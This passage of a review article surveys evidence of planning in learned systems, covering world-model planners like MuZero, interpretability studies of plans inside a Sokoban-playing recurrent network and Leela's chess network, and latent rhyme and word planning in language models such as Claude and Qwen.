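| Getting past a wall | 100% | 88% | 100% |
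| Pushing the block, same goal every time | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Pushing the block, random goals | 21% | 21% | 77% |
| Random goals, more varied training data | 15% | 10% | 100% |

When the goal was always the same, imitation worked as well as ID-WM and far better than the simpler planner. With random goals, imitation usually failed and ID-WM usually succeeded. The simpler planner did no better than imitation on these random goals, so having a planner wasn't enough. Longer plans have many more possible action sequences to search, and small prediction errors add up. The paper's headline gains, 38.5% over competing methods and 135% over single-level planning, are averages over these very different cases.

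ID-WM and the imitation policy are also different systems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding a planner. A test with images comes closer to isolating the effect of the two-stage design, because ID-WM's second stage used the same world model as the single-level planner. The two planners did about equally well when the goal was 25 steps away, with success rates of 90% for ID-WM and 84% for the single-level planner. At 75 steps, ID-WM succeeded half the time and the single-level planner never did. With random goals, ID-WM succeeded only 26% of the time. All these results come from simulations, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ID-WM takes longer to choose its actions than a reactive policy.

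Some researchers are trying to avoid this delay by amortising the planning. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) calls the delay a "planning tax" and replaces the search with a network that picks an action from the current situation and the goal. An earlier version of the method could work out almost perfectly which action led from one moment to the next, but it planned poorly because it struggled to find a workable route between distant situations. ID-WM gives that task to its first stage.

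### When a planner adds most

ID-WM's results suggest that a planner is most useful in situations unlike those in training, but MuZero's results show that this benefit can be limited. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a simplified Pac-Man game and then tested it on new ones. Planning with the learned world model helped very slightly. Planning with a perfect simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. MuZero's search relies on the network's suggested moves and evaluations of positions, which didn't generalize well to the new mazes.

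A poorly guided planner can even do worse than no planner. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's guided search with one that examined every option in turn, MuZero's performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) found that search strengthened both a trained network and a small scoring heuristic. In chess, though, search guided by the network scored under 20% on average against search guided by the heuristic.

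A planner also helps when a single wrong step ruins the result. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, solving a chess puzzle meant getting every move right. Leela's value output alone failed on 4.1% of the puzzles, and Leela with search failed on 0.4%. Their own network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it gave several moves the same near-certain chance of success and could switch between different ways to win without completing any of them. They had to use Stockfish to choose among these moves.

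A system can get better at exact tactics while getting worse at the whole job. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network only on puzzles, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points in overall strength. An employer who tested a planner only on short, tricky problems could therefore misjudge what it would add to everyday work.

More planning time helps only if the planner can use it well. Ruoss and colleagues tested Stockfish twice with about the same total time per position. Its rating was 2,711 when the time was divided equally among the legal moves and 2,935 when Stockfish controlled where it searched. MuZero often gained nothing from extra time. With 625 simulations per move, instead of the 10 to 50 it normally used on most tasks, its median score was 4.7 percentage points lower, possibly because errors in its world model built up over longer simulations.

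An accurate model can make a large difference, as it did in the block-insertion task. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's score more than doubled when it used 625 simulations with the real game as its model. This gave MuZero an unfair advantage, because the real game revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the player can't see.

It is also hard to tell whether a learned model is accurate enough. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) observe in *ACID* that robot planners usually judge a plan by how close its predicted end point is to the goal, without checking whether the robot could carry it out. A plan can look convincing in the model while the real robot drifts off course. Pan (2026) found in *Imagining Before Acting* that a world model can make excellent predictions while ignoring the robot's actions. Such a model would be useless to a planner, because every course of action would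 appear to lead to the same future. Developers therefore can't rely on prediction scores to decide whether a planner is worth adding, and have to run the system with and without one.

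## Plans found inside game-playing networks

Comparing a system with and without its planner does not show whether the network itself plans. To find out, researchers have looked inside a few game-playing networks, mostly ones that play Sokoban or chess.

### How researchers look for a plan

When a network processes a game position, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. If the network plans, the plan should be somewhere in those numbers. Bush and colleagues look for it in three steps.

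They start by guessing what a plan would consist of, and train a probe to find it. A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information out of the activations. For each possible answer $k$, it multiplies the activations $g$ by a set of learned weights $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose the question is which way a box will leave a certain square. If the probe can answer this from the network's activations ten moves before anyone touches the box, the network contains information about what it will do.

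A probe might compute the answer itself rather than extract it from the network's activations. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, or on a network with random weights. If those probes are much less accurate, most of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

The next step is to decode the plan repeatedly while the network computes. A search should leave traces such as half-finished routes, routes that appear and then vanish, and a plan that improves with more computation.

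The last step is an intervention. A network can contain information that it never uses, much as a company's files can contain a forecast that nobody reads. Researchers therefore change the activations, for example by adding the probe's weights for a different answer:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

If the network then carries out the altered plan, the plan is a cause of its behaviour and not just a by-product.

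The method depends on the researchers' initial guess about what the network stores. Bush and colleagues also tested the guess that their network stores a list of its next ten actions (left, left, up, right and so on). Probes for this list did only a little better than probes trained on the board, so they rejected the idea. If they had tested only this guess, they might have concluded that the network had no plan.

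### A Sokoban network with extra time to compute

The Sokoban levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player can push one box at a time and can't pull. During training, the network gets a reward for each box it pushes onto a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of this research examines. Its training is model-free. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates using the numbers of the neighbouring squares. The best-studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, so it performs nine computation steps in sequence. It also keeps its memory from one move to the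 next.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen before. A large conventional network without a memory solved 96%, and a system with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84%. The DRC also did well on levels harder than those it had trained on. Its performance fell by 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one pass per move.

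On the hardest set of levels, a nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing. Explicit planning still did better when there was time for it. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

The designers chose to judge planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should generalise to new levels, learn from little data and benefit from extra time, and their network did all three. But a good enough set of rules might do the same without planning.

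### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, with three layers and three passes per move, on 250 million steps of play. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They probed it for two facts about every square on the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. For most squares, both are "never". Together, the answers form a map of arrows showing where the player and the boxes will go.

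Each probe had only 160 weights, and its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. It still did far better than a similar probe given the board, so the arrows were already in the network.

The researchers then watched the arrows develop. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This route could not work, because the box would have blocked the corridor and the player could never have got behind it to push it further. Within a few steps of computation, the network had replaced it with a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. It then redirected the other box to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time.

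The network also planned routes in levels where the researchers had removed the player. In some of these levels the finished plan later disappeared, and the researchers don't know why. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network planned a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

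These are selected examples, from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see. The interventions give firmer evidence. Bush and colleagues built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box to reach its target. They reflected and rotated these to get 200 levels of each kind. The network normally took the short route. The researchers changed its activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the first arrow along the long route, and they counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

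| Layer changed | Player's path | Player's path, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked, presumably because disturbing the squares on the short route is enough to divert the network. But their success varied greatly between directions, and on average they did much worse than changes based on the trained probes.

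The same study helps explain why idle steps at the start of a level improve the DRC's results. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million transitions for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network solved when made to stand still for five steps first. Both measures rose together. Copies without well-formed plans got no reliable benefit from the extra time, and in the finished network the plan became more accurate with each extra round of computation. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because many other things change as a network trains, but together with the interventions it makes planning the most likely reason that extra time helps.

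### Walking in circles

The interventions used hand-made levels, most of which need little foresight. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested another DRC on a standard set of hard levels. A probe for the boxes' directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The median solution in the training levels takes 30 steps, so the network often has most of its route planned early on.

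Changing the plan was harder in these levels. When the researchers altered the arrow for a box, the network followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures seem reasonable, because the new direction would have left the box stuck against a wall. The figure rises to 82.5% if success means that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Changing the player's arrows worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser measure, which suggests that the network mainly plans for the boxes and fits the player's steps around them. In most cases, when the researchers stopped interfering with a bad plan, the network formed a better one and followed it.

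The study also found that the network sometimes walks the player in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. This loses points and leaves the boxes where they were. The researchers recorded 13,702 such loops in the medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

One hypothesis is that walking in circles gives the network more time to compute before a push it can't undo. A plan scores 100% when the probe's arrows match everything the network later does. Plans were worse at the start of loops, scoring 51% compared with 68% at similar moments outside loops. They then improved faster during loops, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60 outside them.

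More direct tests also suggest that most loops exist because they give the network time, though a few may be accidents. Making the network stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the network followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks stood still more often, but the total time they spent on loops and standing still stayed roughly the same. Training never rewarded delay directly. The network learned to delay because the benefit outweighed the penalty for the extra steps.

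Giving the network six idle steps for extra planning raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with those steps, the network without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Much of the benefit comes from a few moments when a mistake can't be undone, as it did for the simulated prey that planned only when crossing open ground.

The study does not conclude that the network searches among alternative plans. The researchers found no sign that it held two complete plans at once, and they tried but failed to find a score for each plan. The number of idle steps that a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. They have low confidence in this negative result, but it matters because a network that makes one plan and repairs it might not be comparing alternatives.

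### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went some way toward settling this by examining the network's weights. The three layers together store 96 numbers for every square. The researchers went through all 96 by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold pieces of routes. One such channel is high on every square from which the player will push a box to the right, so anyone can read the plan without a probe. Some path channels cover the near future and others cover later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. Of the other 37 numbers, some record the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

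To test these labels, the researchers wiped the stored values in the path channels at each step, so that the network had to work them out again from the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced the share by only 10.5%, and wiping 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. The drop from wiping all the path channels roughly measures what the network gains by carrying a plan from one step to the next. It probably understates the value of planning, because the network could still begin a new plan at every step.

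A simplified example shows how the network forms a route. A corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network first marks the two ends of this route in its "push right" channel, square 1 because the box is there and square 6 because it is next to the target. If each update extends the route by one square from each end, the network has marked squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 after one update and all six squares after two. Extending the route only from the box would take five updates.

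The weights that extend a route encode the fact that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right. Similar weights cover the other directions and let routes turn, though they favour going straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a route from running through them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a world model. The network learned it from training on rewards.

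The same weights let the network backtrack. If a wall blocks square 4 in the example, the negative value there spreads back to square 3, then 2, then 1, erasing the route. Another route can then replace it.

When two routes would take a box off the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. To show this, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but only one was left within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both remained.

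The network forms alternative routes and chooses between them, which the earlier study could not confirm. It chooses crudely, by the strength of each route at a particular square rather than by predicting how many points the whole plan will earn. Short routes tend to win only because they join up first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. The network still meets Bush and colleagues' three requirements for planning, because it forms possible routes, rejects those that its partial world model rules out, and acts on what is left.

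Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They treat the values in the path channels as its internal objective, since targets create positive values and obstacles create negative ones. They note that this objective differs slightly from the training reward, which penalises every step, whereas the path channels don't represent a plan's length. This reading is generous, because the values are a good guide to which pushes are possible and useful, but it is less clear that they represent a goal the network would pursue in other ways.

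Other tests support the account of how routes form. When the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer wall). They also found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random weights.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder case for this kind of research, because nobody knows what a complete plan in chess would look like inside a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked a narrower question, whether Leela's network considers its own later moves when it picks the next one. They studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters and switched off the tree search that normally surrounds it, so the network chose each move in a single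 forward pass. Like the DRC, it keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board.

The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller network did not, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should help it choose the knight move.

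To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the changed position, copied the activations for a single square into its run on the original position, and measured how far its confidence in the correct move fell. They used log odds, defined for a probability $p$ as

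$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in the layer highlighted in the paper, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

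The researchers then examined how information gets from the third move to the first. Networks of this type contain attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the input, which here are squares on the board. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers erased that single connection, one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Erasing the head's 4,095 other connections all at once had much less effect.

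Other heads link squares the way knights, bishops or rooks move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that these heads carry from the third move's landing square, only in heads matching the piece that makes that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a similar probe on a network with random weights.

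The results are strong for the puzzles the researchers chose, but they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also examined only the best line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines.

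Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that information about the fifth move affects Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, and that there are faint traces of the seventh, which is the player's fourth. The same head in the twelfth layer also carries information back from these later moves. It matters most when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece and the player then moves to another square. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. The twelfth-layer head is also more active when checkmate is near, while another head matters more in longer puzzles without a checkmate.

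This patchiness could mean that the network plans using specialised components, or that it has learned many patterns, each several moves long, and recognises them without working anything out. Cruz accepts that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But he points out that the head responds to the same patterns whether they begin at the first move or later in the line, which suggests something more general than a list of memorised positions.

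To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves. Disturbing the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network therefore represents the continuations of both lines. The result is weaker evidence that it compares them in any elaborate way, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of two favourites tends to strengthen the other. The evidence for comparison is stronger in the Sokoban case, where researchers have found the connections through which one route suppresses another.

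### Correct moves that don't reach the output

A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested what Leela would play if it stopped at each layer, by passing that layer's activations directly to the stage that chooses a move. Its playing rating rose from about 350 before the first layer to about 2,270 after the last. But in many puzzles, the full network played a wrong move even though stopping at a middle layer would have produced the correct one.

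The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They used much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles lead to checkmate, and about half of those are mate in two, where looking ahead a single step should be enough.

A middle layer might have found the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests and got similar but somewhat weaker results. The square of the third move again had an unusually large influence, and probes could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first just before its last block of processing.

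The network tended to replace the winning move with a more cautious one. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers also increasingly favour moves that keep the player's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. This caution is presumably sensible in most games, but in many puzzles the winning move looks reckless.

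Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed adjustment to the network's activations. An adjustment that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129. With it, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bolder play on puzzles that reward it, rather than from recovering answers the network had already found.

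Leela's network is trained to imitate a tree search, and that search did not favor caution in these positions. When the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The complete chess program also finds the correct move if it has enough time to search.

In these positions, Leela falls short of the third requirement for planning, that the result should influence what the system does. The look-ahead makes the right move more likely, but a habit has more influence on the move Leela plays. Assuming that the look-ahead decides Leela's moves would therefore lead to wrong predictions in thousands of puzzles, while judging by the moves alone would wrongly suggest that the network couldn't solve them.

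### How unintended the planning was

The Sokoban network learned to grow routes from both ends and to backtrack without being programmed to, but its designers did hope that it would plan. They wrote that they would trust ordinary training methods "to discover the capacity to plan", and they gave the network several rounds of computation per move to make this easier. Its memory has the shape of the board and passes information between neighbouring squares, which suits growing a route gradually. The designers also chose a puzzle that is very hard to solve without foresight.

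Designs less suited to planning are therefore more informative. Bush and colleagues examined a nine-layer DRC that runs through its layers only once per move. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and it too contained a plan that improved with extra time. They also examined a conventional network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Its plan for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plan for the player up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned the boxes' moves first. Interventions changed its behaviour as predicted, though the researchers had to make them four times as strong. They call this evidence preliminary. If it is confirmed, a network can plan by using many layers instead of repeated computation, and doesn't need the DRC's special design.

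Even these networks process the board as a grid, and all were trained on Sokoban. Bush and colleagues have early results from a simplified Pac-Man, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Leela's designers had less reason to want planning inside the network, because they had attached a search procedure to do it. In that respect, its look-ahead is the more surprising of the two. But the version that Jenner and colleagues studied had been trained to predict the choices of a planner, an earlier version of Leela that used tree search. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network trained to predict planners might reproduce their reasoning, and Leela fits that suggestion well. The network's input also gave it some help with the rules, by describing which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move.

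Leela is therefore poor evidence that planning will appear in a network that learns without a planner's help. It is better evidence about amortisation, in which a network learns a planner's answers. Such a network may store good rules of thumb, as Leela's cautious later layers seem to, and also learn to do some of the looking ahead itself. A company that replaced its planner with a network trained on the planner's decisions couldn't assume it had removed the planning.

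## How far language models plan ahead within a text

Players need foresight to do well at Sokoban and chess. Language models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text, which seems to require much less foresight. Yet they write verses that rhyme and programs whose early lines prepare for later ones. A model might do this by choosing a suitable token at each step, without planning what comes later.

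Some words, though, are hard to predict without a guess about later ones. Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next word will be "a" or "an". If the profession that follows has a 70% chance of being "accountant", 10% "auditor" and 20% "bookkeeper", the correct probability for "an" is 70% + 10% = 80%. A model can get this right by estimating the profession before it writes "a" or "an". Training on ordinary text can therefore reward looking ahead by a word or two. It is less clear how much further models look, and whether the later words they anticipate affect the words they write before them.

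### Why a readable future is not a plan

A probe can often predict a later word from a model's activations, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this doesn't prove planning. They imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan, because each number follows from the one before.

Their definition of latent planning therefore has two conditions. A representation of a word or idea must cause the model to produce that word or idea later than the next token (forward planning). It must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or idea (backward planning). For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the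 capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case in which other researchers had treated a successful probe as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the model wrote anything. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The sentences didn't prepare for a particular animal either. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many animals.

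### Claude's rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case that meets both conditions. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had written the second line without planning its ending, and only then chosen a last word that rhymed and made sense.

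To check, they trained a second network to break Claude's activations into features, each of which responds mostly to one thing, such as a word or a sound, and then traced how the features influenced one another. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

Interventions showed that these features affected what Claude wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. They could also make Claude end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by injecting a feature for that word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by activating features that promote comparisons. This helps explain why Claude wrote "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal.

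The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually built a sensible line around the word. In a poem about moonlight, for instance, it added a meadow so that the line could end in "green". This shows that Claude can write toward a word it has been given, but not that it usually picks one in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the others, or the second network may have missed the features.

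### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, which let them examine how planning changes with size.

Their main task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as the one for "accountant". The correct article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured recall separately for each article. Recall for "an", for example, is the share of cases needing "an" in which the model wrote it.

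Every model had a recall above 80% for "a". The two smallest models had zero recall for "an" because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose steadily through the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

Small models can fail this way even when they can work out the answer. In a similar task, models had to complete sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Even the smallest models could do the subtraction, but they tended to write "there are 1 dog" because they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

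Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active just before the article and that activated other features promoting "an". Setting such planning features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five raised it sharply in cases the model had got wrong. Both effects appeared almost entirely in cases that needed "an". This makes sense, because "a" is the more common article and a model can default to it without planning. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

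The feature for "accountant" must influence "an" through intermediate steps, rather than promoting it directly because the two words are associated. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the benefit mostly vanished. They also found the same kind of planning features for "is 1 dog". They argue that a model is much less likely to treat this phrase as one long word, which would leave it nothing to plan, than "an accountant".

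The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also had planning features, and boosting them helped. Far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. The ability therefore seems to develop gradually rather than appear all at once at 14 billion parameters.

The models' planning also varies between tasks. In a Spanish version of the task, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and interventions did little, mainly because there were few planning features to change. Interventions worked better for Chinese measure words, which resemble "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. In a small test with ten sentences, swapping one sentence's planning features for another's produced the other sentence's measure word in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that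 the models have no general planning mechanism and learn to plan separately for different situations, starting with common ones.

### Little planning in Qwen's couplets

Planning a rhyme can mean looking a whole line ahead, whereas choosing an article means looking one word ahead to its noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines and asked them to write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound are counted.

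The model seemed to rhyme mostly by improvising. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. As the line neared its end, features that mark the end of a line of verse became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted those for a different one. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the line often changed too, so the researchers tested whether those changes prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and altered lines, then had the model complete both while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either version, so the altered lines hadn't made it easier to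 reach.

The larger models did show signs of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word became active shortly before the model wrote that word, such as one for "night" ahead of "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in simple stories, the models sometimes adapted the wording to fit, for example by giving a character "a recurring dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced a sensible text that included the word and prepared for it.

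### Where open models keep the rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much broader conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present even in the smallest of these models.

They used a simpler method than Anthropic's. To redirect a model from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they averaged its activations over many first lines of each kind and took the difference:

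$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

They added $s$ to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

Researchers tested backward planning by deleting a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asking the model to complete the second line. If the model had chosen the earlier words of "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to lead up to a word like "trick", it should often return to that sound even without seeing the first line. In every model, the original sound came back more often than expected by chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a different rhyme led to the new rhyme nearly as reliably.

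Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Steering at the line break, where Anthropic had found Claude's plan, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models. *Where's the Plan?* examined this difference in 14 models from three families, including Meta's Llama. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for some of the larger models, averaged over five pairs of this kind.

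| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest model of each family, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3 27B used the information there. The others kept attending to the rhyme word as they wrote. They are a real example of what Hanna and Ameisen's number sequence illustrates, that a probe can detect upcoming text at a position even when the information there has almost no effect on what the model writes.

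In Gemma-3 27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network's layers, mostly through five attention heads. Five pairs of lines are a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67% and 7%, the next-highest figure for any model, is far too large to be due to chance.

### Planned and improvised code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's carrot couplet to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The model produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This rhymes as well as Claude's line, but the researchers found no plan behind it, because features for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write that word.

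Researchers have used a strict definition of planning, under which the model must represent a specific later token that isn't in the prompt. Suppressing that representation must change the next token, change at least one of the tokens in between, and remove the planned token from the output.

By this definition, the same model did plan in some programming problems. One problem was to sort a list of school subjects by mark, the second value in each entry. Programmers usually count from zero, so the code has to refer to the mark as position 1. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the model wrote the "1", when it was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The example is persuasive but not conclusive, because the feature could partly reflect the word "second" in the instructions.

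Nainani and colleagues examined 60 problems that the model could solve. They classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and couldn't clearly classify the other 36. They found no rule that explained when the model planned and when it improvised.

They also compared it with its base version, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow requests (instruction tuning). The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned for the wrong thing. In one problem that required a formula, it had features for the correct token "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a planning ability that the base model already has. But there were only 24 problems, and the planned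 ones may have been harder.

Other evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Maar and colleagues found more planning in tuned models than in base models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" after a subtraction. They suggest that practice explains the difference, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

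### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of planning. Nainani and colleagues looked for signs that a model was aiming for a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues looked for signs that it was aiming for a rhyming sound. A model aiming for a word that rhymes with "grab it", but not yet for "habit" specifically, could count as improvising in the first study and planning in the second.

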